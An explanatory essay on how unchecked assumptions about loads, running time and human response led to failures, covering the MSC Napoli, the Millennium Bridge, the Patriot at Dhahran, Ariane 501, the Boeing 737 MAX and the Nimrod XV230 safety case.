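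The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety, which seems right, although the pilots' allowance for wind only just covered it. With a real 5-knot tailwind, the aircraft would have taken off with less thrust than the regulations required. That shortfall alone would not necessarily have endangered it. Something else, such as a much larger weight error, would also have had to go wrong. In December 2023 a cargo 737 took off from East Midlands Airport about 10 tonnes heavier than its crew expected because they had used the wrong load sheet. Its tail hit the runway, damaging the aircraft but injuring nobody (AAIB, 2024).

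The airline already knew about the title problem. On 10 July, the first day of flights under the upgraded system, a dispatcher and a manager noticed an adult passenger listed as a child, and a check found two more. Nobody filed a safety report, but staff began checking each day's bookings by hand and changing "Miss" to "Ms". On 17 July the programmers automated the change, but only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The teams making the manual corrections were off over the following weekend. Online check-in for the Palma flight opened early on Monday, and a programmer was modifying the automatic fix that day, which may have stopped it from working. Three of the airline's aircraft left the UK on Tuesday with wrong load sheets.

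The pilots had a last chance to catch the mistake. They noticed that the load sheet gave a takeoff weight 1,606 kg below the flight plan's prediction and listed 65 children instead of 29. The commander thought 65 was high but plausible, because before the shutdown he had seen many passengers cancel or change trips at short notice. A known weight change of more than 500 kg required a new load sheet, but the pilots had no reason to apply that rule to a difference they believed they could explain.

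### The part of the MSC Napoli that nobody had to check

The *MSC Napoli*, 276 metres long, was one of the largest container ships in the world when it was built in 1991. On 18 January 2007, its hull failed at the engine room as it headed into a storm in the English Channel, in waves up to 9 metres high. All 26 crew abandoned ship in a lifeboat, and helicopters picked them up unhurt. Salvors later beached the ship in Branscombe Bay, Devon. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) explains the failure in its *Report on the investigation of the structural failure of MSC Napoli* (2008).

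The ship's loading computer used the container weights that shippers had declared, which European ports did not have to check. After the accident, salvors weighed every container as they removed it. Most of those below deck were waterlogged, but about 660 from the deck had stayed dry. Of these, 137 (about one in five) differed from their declared weights by more than 3 tonnes, and the largest difference was 20 tonnes. Together, the 137 containers weighed 312 tonnes more than declared. Investigators also checked the positions of 700 containers and found that 53 were in the wrong place or were not the containers listed.

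Before the *Napoli* sailed, it was about 1,250 tonnes heavier at Antwerp than the sum of everything its officers knew to be aboard. Officers can make this comparison by working out a ship's total weight from how deep it floats. The *Napoli* often sailed with unexplained weight of this kind, although the charterer's two surveys in 2005 had found no significant discrepancy.

The bending of a ship's hull depends on where the weight sits as well as how much there is. The *Napoli* normally floated in a hogged condition, with its middle bent upwards, and extra containers near the bow or stern would bend it further. At the engine room, the bending moment in still water was 2,243 meganewton metres (MNm), just under 99 per cent of the limit for going to sea, so undeclared weight could have taken the ship past the limit. The MAIB had too few dry containers to tell whether it did, but judged that any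 effect was extremely small compared with the variation in wave loads, and too small to break the hull alone.

A second assumption, built into the construction rules, mattered far more. When a ship bends upwards in the middle, its bottom is compressed and the plates can buckle. The French classification society Bureau Veritas, which approved the design, required buckling calculations only for the middle 40 per cent of the length. Its rules let the hull's strength decrease gradually towards the ends, on the assumption that bending loads do too. This worked on most ships of the time because the engine room was close to the stern. But the *Napoli* had a slender hull that narrowed towards the stern, so its builders had to put the large engine room further forward, where the bending stress was almost as high as amidships. At the same point, they switched from stiffeners running along the hull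 to frames running across it, which resist this compression poorly. The rules did not require a buckling calculation there, and neither the builder nor the society made one.

Consultants later applied the society's formula to the engine room and found that several panels failed the check, the worst at 1.7 times its allowed load. The exact figure is uncertain because the formula was meant for flat panels amidships, and the curved parts of this hull would have resisted buckling better than it predicts. Still, a routine calculation in 1990 would probably have shown the weakness.

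Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the Norwegian counterpart of Bureau Veritas, had taken over the ship's classification in 2002 without having to reassess the hull. After the accident, DNV and Bureau Veritas each estimated the total bending moment on the hull in the storm and the bending moment at which it would collapse.

| | Load in the storm | Capacity of the hull |
|---|---|---|
| DNV | 3,400–4,300 MNm | 4,200–4,950 MNm |
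| Bureau Veritas | 3,650–4,170 MNm | 4,600–4,700 MNm |

DNV's ranges overlap, so on its figures the storm could have broken the hull without any further load. Bureau Veritas found a gap of at least 430 MNm, but its load estimate left out whipping, the vibration that runs through a hull when the bow slams into a wave. It calculated that whipping increased the wave load by 30 per cent. Subtracting the still-water load of 2,243 MNm from its estimate leaves a wave load of up to 1,927 MNm, and 30 per cent of that is about 580 MNm, more than enough to close the gap. The University of Southampton found no significant effect from whipping, but it could effectively model only one of the ways a hull slams. The size of the effect on the *Napoli* is therefore uncertain.

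The ship's speed also added to the load. It was heading into the waves at 11 knots, and DNV calculated that a change of 5 knots altered the wave load by about 10 per cent. The waves were severe but within the range designers were supposed to allow for.

Some commentary gave the containers a larger role than this evidence supports. Freight News' *Weight misdeclaration contributed to Napoli sinking* reports the more careful view of an insurer, the TT Club, that false weights were not a primary cause but reduce safety margins. In Port Strategy's *A closer look at accident findings*, the European Shippers' Council complained that the debate neglected misplaced containers, arguing that even with perfect declarations, up to 10 per cent would end up in a stack other than the one planned. The MAIB's audit supports both points, but correcting every weight and position would not have strengthened the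 engine room.

The container errors were discovered only because a salvage team had to unload the wreck one box at a time. The hull had been weak for almost 16 years. At the MAIB's request, classification societies screened more than 1,500 container ships for similar weaknesses. By the time the report came out, they had found 12 that needed strengthening or other remedies and 10 borderline cases that needed closer study. Those 12 ships had been trading normally with hulls that might not survive a severe storm.

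### The Millennium Bridge and the critical number

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, perhaps 100,000 people came that day, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at once. The bridge began to sway from side to side, and many people held on to the handrails. *Dynamic Results* (Taylor, 2002) reports that the operators limited the number of people on the bridge on 11 June, but the shaking kept coming back, and they closed it the next day.

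Arup, the engineering firm for London's Millennium Bridge, had not expected a crowd to push sideways so hard or to fall into step so easily. A walker pushes the deck gently left and right while shifting weight from one foot to the other, completing one cycle every two steps. On a still deck, people walk independently and most of these pushes cancel out. When the deck moves, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and their pushes then tend to increase the movement.

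After the closure, the engineers tested the bridge with walkers. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) published the research and the design of the repair in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, the engineers' account in Ingenia, describes pedestrians as "negative dampers". Damping, such as friction in the joints, drains energy from a vibration and makes it die away, whereas people walking on a swaying bridge add energy to it.

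A simple model shows why this produces a threshold. Suppose the bridge resists sideways motion with a force equal to its damping, c, multiplied by its speed. Suppose too that each walker pushes in the direction of motion with an average force of k multiplied by the same speed. With N walkers spread evenly, the damping left is

c − N × k

This reaches zero at the critical number of walkers, c / k. Any sway dies away when fewer people are on the bridge, but grows with each swing when there are more, until people stop walking or grab the rail. This would explain why the movement seemed to switch on and off in the engineers' tests.

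Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) puts the Millennium Bridge's measured damping at only about 1 per cent of critical damping, the level at which a displaced bridge would return to rest without swinging. Estimates of the critical number of walkers, at which their steps cancel the bridge's damping, go as low as 160. On that figure, 80 people would cancel half the damping, and a steady push in time with the bridge's sway would move it twice as far as when it was empty. With 144 people the same push would move it ten times as far, and with 160 the sway would grow without any outside push. The opening-day crowd of up to 2,000 was clearly far above this threshold, although dividing it by 160 would exaggerate the overload because the crowd was spread over three spans.

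Researchers still disagree about what walkers do to make a bridge sway. Arup's first explanation was that they walked in time with each other and the bridge. *Emergence of London Millennium Bridge Instability* (2021) calls the evidence for this scant, and notes that the most definitive study found only about 20 per cent of the crowd walking in time with the deck. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* proposes a model in which people keep their balance by choosing where to place each foot, and their pushes can add to the sway even if they never fall into step. The dispute affects how engineers should predict the critical number of walkers for a new bridge. The existence of a critical number is much less in doubt, because the full-scale tests showed it directly.

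Besides the crowd, the sway needed only low damping and a deck that could swing slowly from side to side, neither of which was unusual. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005) reports that the bridge's dynamics did not differ significantly from those of other footbridges of similar span, and that several others had recently behaved in the same way. As early as 1972, a German report had described strong sideways vibration on a new footbridge carrying 300 to 400 people, but few engineers knew of the report, and the design codes had not taken it into account.

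Arup repaired the bridge by increasing its damping, without limiting the number of walkers. In the model, doubling the damping doubles the critical number of walkers. The engineers fitted 91 dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

### Gradual loss of margin and sudden thresholds

A load error uses up margin gradually when its effects grow in proportion to its size. On the TUI flight, the missing 1,244 kg required 0.6 percentage points more thrust, and twice the error would have required roughly twice as much. Such errors can give the crew a warning. In 2017 the pilot of another 737 taking off from Malta had to pull the controls back much further than normal. The AAIB traced this to a load sheet that assumed the passengers were spread evenly through the cabin, when more sat towards the front. The position of the weight mattered more than the total, as on flight 5481, and the Malta pilot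 could feel the difference while he still had enough control to correct it.

At a threshold, a small increase in load changes how a system behaves. Engineers watching 50 people walk across the Millennium Bridge would have learned very little about how it would behave with 200, because the sway grows slowly at first and then very fast. They would have learned much more by measuring the damping. In the simple model, each added person reduces the damping by the same amount, so engineers could use a few measurements with small crowds to estimate how many people would reduce it to zero.

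Many errors that grow gradually also cause sudden failure once they pass a threshold. As flight 5481's centre of gravity moved back, the elevator deflection it needed increased smoothly, but once the elevator reached its stop, pushing harder on the controls had no further effect. The bending moment in the *Napoli*'s hull also rose smoothly with weight and wave height. But when the weakest plates buckled, they passed their load to neighbouring plates that had little strength to spare, and the hull collapsed.

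Neither crew could see how little margin they had left. The *Napoli*'s loading computer compared the load with a limit that did not account for buckling at the engine room. On flight 5481, the pilots checked the elevator before takeoff by moving the control column through its range. The column still went fully forward, but the misrigging had put it about 9 degrees out of line with the elevator, which stopped at half its proper travel.

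A large enough load error can still cause an accident without another fault. In 1987 a Beech 1900C, an earlier model of the Charlotte aircraft, crashed at Homer, Alaska, with its elevator working normally, because its centre of gravity was extremely far back. Smaller errors are more common and usually cause harm only in combination with another problem. The average weights had probably been wrong for years of ordinary departures before flight 5481, which crashed after its elevator had been faulty for two days.

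## What happens when a system is used differently from what its assessment assumed?

Assumptions about running time, setting and users can be as wrong as assumptions about weight. In 1991 a Patriot air defence battery failed to track an incoming missile after running for about 100 hours. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because it used some software written for the Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after their pilots did not respond to a fault in the way Boeing had assumed they would. In all three cases, someone already had information that contradicted the assumption.

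### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and injuring about 100. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

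The Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles per hour). They expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

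When a Patriot's radar picks up an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the radar should next detect it. The radar then processes signals only from an area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the prediction is far enough off, the radar searches empty sky and the system discards a real missile as a false alarm.

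### How a tenth of a second became half a kilometre

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where the digits after the point stand for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

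0.1 = 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer's registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. They kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest, so the stored value was

0.00011001100110011001100

The missing digits repeat the pattern of the full number, shifted 20 places to the right. Each place halves the value, so the missing part is 0.1 / 2²⁰, or about 0.000000095. The computed length of each clock tick was therefore about a ten-millionth of a second too short. A hundred hours contain 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error is 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. The University of Minnesota's *The Patriot Missile Failure* gives the same figure.

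GAO lists the error for different running times. The last column here is scaled up from a measurement by Israeli forces, who found that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours.

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
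| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The system loses track of a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent. The distances in metres are probably a little too high, because they imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and Mach 5 is closer to 1,700. At Mach 5, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large for the system to track the missile.

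Rounding alone should not have caused this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too short by almost the same amount, the error cancels out when the computer subtracts one from the other. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why it did not cancel out. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but they inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result contained the whole error that had accumulated since the system was switched on.

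If Skeel is right, a change meant to improve accuracy against Scuds made the running time matter. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed. A Scud flies 2.5 times as fast as the aircraft the designers had in mind, and a running time of 100 hours is 25 times that of, say, a four-hour stay. The shift at Dhahran was therefore more than 60 times what the same programming mistake would have produced in the intended use.

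### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. A shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours means a shift of 50 per cent after 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours. According to GAO, officials did not calculate this limit from the data. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other batteries ran for less than eight hours at a time.

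The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way. They did not specify how long was too long, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

Alpha Battery's last run must have begun by 21 February, the day of that message, and it had passed the 20-hour limit by the following day. For at least three days the battery could not have tracked a Scud, although it appeared to be working. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports that its operators were expecting the missile on the night of the attack, because a unit further forward had tracked it, but their screens showed no sign of it.

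Saǧlam reports that the tapes with the new software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but were sent without the highest delivery priority. The Seattle Times (1991), drawing on Army documents, also reports that the software was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

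The crew could have managed without the tape by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3 per cent of the battery's time and kept the shift to about 20 per cent.

GAO describes short stays as part of the original design but mentions no maximum running time given to the crews. The crews knew how long their batteries had been running, but only the Project Office knew that this mattered. It would have learned that the assumption was false if it had asked each battery for its running time. The Army also had portable data recorders, but American commanders did not use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and the Project Office treated their findings as peculiar to Israeli practice.

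The clock error explains why the Patriot battery did not fire, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. According to GulfLINK, a US military website on the war, the Army first claimed success rates of 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, then reduced them to 70 and 40. A House subcommittee that investigated in 1992 was sceptical of the Patriot's record.

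### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency appointed an Inquiry Board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer that steered it. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. The design was practically the same as on the Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

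The error occurred in a part of the software that had no purpose in flight. Before launch, an alignment function works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On the Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could stop the countdown in its last seconds and resume without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

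During that time it calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as the Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds into the sequence the value became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

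The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The backup did not help because the designers had planned mainly for random hardware faults, which rarely occur in two units at once. A design error in software affects every copy that receives the same input.

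### Three unprotected variables

The programmers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables that might become too large to convert. They protected four but left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the project had set a target of using no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

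The assumption held for horizontal bias on the Ariane 4, whose trajectory keeps the value well below the limit for the first 40 seconds. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables, so the assumption may have been correct there without anyone having verified it.

Several of the companies and agencies involved had agreed to the decision, but the source code did not mention the justification for it. The project had so much documentation that Lions considers the assumption to have been effectively hidden from outside reviewers, though not on purpose.

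Two sets of tests could have exposed the error. The supplier of the inertial units tested them rigorously for environmental conditions, but was not required to test them against the Ariane 5 trajectory because the partners had jointly agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Such a test could have been done on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals and turning the unit on a table.

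Engineers also simulated complete flights many times, using the new trajectory and much of the real equipment, but they replaced the inertial units with software models. The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. The project dropped it in 1992 for four reasons:

- The artificial signals would not be precise enough to test navigation.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them hard to connect.
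- Some equipment failures could be simulated only with a model.
- The units counted as fully qualified by the supplier's own tests.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought an imprecise test of the real unit would have been better than none. The fourth reason was the weakest. The engineers running the flight simulations left out the unit because the supplier had tested it, but the supplier's tests did not cover the new trajectory because the specification had omitted it.

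After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual trajectory of flight 501, and it failed in the same way. The partners could have run this test before launch with the planned trajectory. Calculating the horizontal bias by hand for the first 40 seconds and comparing it with the limit of 32,767 might have been enough. The flight simulation team had the trajectory, and the programmers knew the limit. The partners also had far more time than the Army had in 1991, since they had chosen the new trajectory themselves.

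The *Lady D* inherited a passenger limit that was already wrong for the boat on which it was based, whereas the inertial unit was reliable on the Ariane 4. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem, because none of them reached the values at which the conversion fails.

The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also told engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values, and to check each one against the equipment's limits.

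### Assumptions about pilots on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a false sensor reading had activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down.

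Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise its nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of two angle-of-attack sensors and operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

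Boeing's safety assessment considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and classified this as a "major" hazard in normal flight, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for design, procedures and training, and in this case it depended on what pilots would do.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without unusual skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

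This assumption was the most clearly documented of the three. The FAA wrote in its flight-test guidance that "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action", and Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. Writing these assumptions down did not lead anyone to test them under realistic conditions.

### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt heavier controls, saw the trim wheel turning and noticed the nose going down. But the engineers did not simulate the faults that might activate MCAS, because they wanted to study the response regardless of the cause.

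The cause mattered because a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings. On both accident flights, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on around lift-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which set off more alerts. Pilots have separate checklists for some of these problems, so the crews had to decide which to follow first while the aircraft was pushing its nose down.

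The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS with their trim switches each time it activated, more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few activations. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. That crew's captain used the cutout switches, but only after several activations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* credits a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, with recognising the problem. The captain recorded several of the alerts in the maintenance log but not that he had used the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't know he had.

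After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false reading and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But MCAS had already left the stabiliser in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS activated once more.

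The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The trouble lay more in diagnosing the fault than in slow reactions. The Ethiopian captain began trimming about three seconds after the first MCAS movement ended, and the Lion Air crew trimmed repeatedly for minutes. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but here the first movements lasted 9 or 10 seconds and then stopped. This, along with the alarms, may have made the fault harder to recognise.

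### What Boeing had learned in 2012

Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. According to CBS News, the company assumed that a pilot could respond to an MCAS fault in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the resulting condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes a November 2012 email in which a Boeing employee wrote that "the reaction time was long". The result appeared in six internal reports over several years, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers.

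According to AirInsight, the House committee found that four Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf in certification knew of the test, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The U.S. House of Representatives hearing record lists a slide titled "10 seconds catastrophic", based on a Boeing document dated 11 June 2018, more than four months before the first crash.

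The 2012 result came from only one test, on an early version of MCAS. Boeing changed the system in 2016 and, after pilots had tried the new version in a simulator, left the hazard classification unchanged. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. Still, the 2012 result should have prompted more tests. If a test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond, there was little reason to expect airline pilots to respond reliably within four. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

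Some critics blamed the crews and the airlines' maintenance. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations. Even if better-trained crews would have coped, the safety assessment would still have failed, because it had to hold for the pilots who would actually fly the aircraft.

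Boeing could have run a better check with modest effort, because it already had the simulator. Its engineers could have fed in a false angle-of-attack reading instead of moving the stabiliser directly, so that the pilots faced all the alerts at once. Testing several ordinary airline crews would have been more informative than using one test pilot, because people differ in how they respond. These tests would have taken more work than calculating the Patriot's running limit. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

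The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic had also been a warning, because a series of failure messages had not helped the crew work out that the airspeed probes were blocked. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and require their use in certification. It wanted manufacturers to reassess other airliners as well as the 737 MAX, because the safety assessments for those aircraft might rest on the same assumption.

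## Why do assumptions go unchecked?

Unlike the boats, airliners and rocket in the earlier accidents, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a formal safety case. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft but had not properly assessed it.

The Nimrod's history supports several explanations for unchecked assumptions. The people responsible took decades of flying as proof that the aircraft was safe, and three organisations each relied on work that another had not finished. A shortage of money is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Critics also blame the safety case method itself, but neither they nor its defenders have much data.

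### A fire in the dry bay

Nimrod XV230 had just taken on fuel from a tanker aircraft when its crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay. They turned for Kandahar airfield at once. About six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference, in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the crew could not have fought the fire because it started in a part of the lower fuselage they could not reach, with no automatic extinguishers.

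*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an investigation for the Defence Secretary, traced the fire to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, which carries hot air from one engine to another so that pilots can restart an engine in flight. The duct ran along the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes, according to a summary of the case by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. In about 1979 British Aerospace extended the hot ducting to supply an extra air-conditioning pack, and in about 1989 it installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

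Haddon-Cave thought that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in the bay and ignited on the duct, which could reach about 400 degrees. The next most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling in the bay. The exact source is uncertain because the crash site was in hostile territory and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel.

The Nimrod is a less clear-cut example of a false deployment assumption than the *Lady D*, because hot ducts beside fuel pipes are dangerous however an aircraft is used. Still, if the fuel came from an overflow, the accident depended on equipment that was not in the original design. The RAF had also changed how it used the Nimrod, which it bought to patrol the sea but flew heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq from the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases for old military aircraft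 described them "as designed" and ignored wear and maintenance problems. In effect, they applied conclusions about a new aircraft in nominal conditions to an old one.

### How three organisations approved the Nimrod

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

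BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, in which it decided what to do about the outstanding hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

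At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concludes that BAE deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards were unfinished. But the project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. A careful reader would probably have noticed that so many hazards were unfinished.

The project team then graded H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, its leader later told the inquest that the team had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have rated it higher. He said a higher rating would have led to further action. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the bay.

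Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The people at Kinloss flew and repaired the aircraft, so they knew most about how its use had changed.

Haddon-Cave believes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. That is plausible for the duct, since anyone who inspected the bay could see that heat and fuel were close together. It's less certain that the analysts would have foreseen an overflow during refuelling, but they didn't need to, because moving or shielding the duct would have reduced the danger from any source of fuel.

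### Thirty years as proof

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore looked like a formality to them. Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but much of that flying took place before the aircraft reached its final form.

| Change | Approximate date | Years of service with the change by 2001 |
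|---|---|---|
| Cross-feed duct | 1969 | 32 |
| Extra duct for the air-conditioning pack | 1979 | 22 |
| Permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment | 1989 | 12 |
| Heavier operational use | late 1990s | a few |

When work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had flown with the full combination of equipment for less than half of its time in service, and had used that equipment more heavily for only a few years. No number of flights without refuelling could reveal an overflow that happens only during refuelling.

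The Nimrod's safety record also looked better than it was. The fleet had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to accept them as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". The fire needed both escaped fuel and a hot surface, and the fleet had already had trouble with its fuel system and its ducts. Those who thought the aircraft safe were counting crashes, but they would have learned more from counting leaks and duct failures. The RAF did not monitor trends in the leaks.

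Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the same problem in general terms in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. She notes that success can lead to failure by changing how people perceive risk, and that safety work often treats a system as static throughout its life. The *Lady D*'s eight years without a major incident fit this pattern well, but the Boeing 737 MAX does not, because Boeing had a worrying simulator result years before the aircraft carried passengers. A good record is probably the most common reason people leave an old assumption alone, but it cannot explain why they leave a new one unchecked.

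### Approval carried over from the past

The *Lady D*'s passenger limit came from other boats, and the Ariane 5 reused software from the Ariane 4. A long-serving aircraft can likewise stay approved on the basis of its own past.

The ministry's project team for the RAF's Tornado fleet prepared the *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (Tornado IPTL, 2004) to write down the "implicit safety cases" for two versions of the aircraft. The team deemed these cases to exist already on 29 April 2003. Any later change that affected the aircraft's release to service needed an explicit safety case. The team therefore had to argue for new changes, but for everything older it was recording an existing approval.

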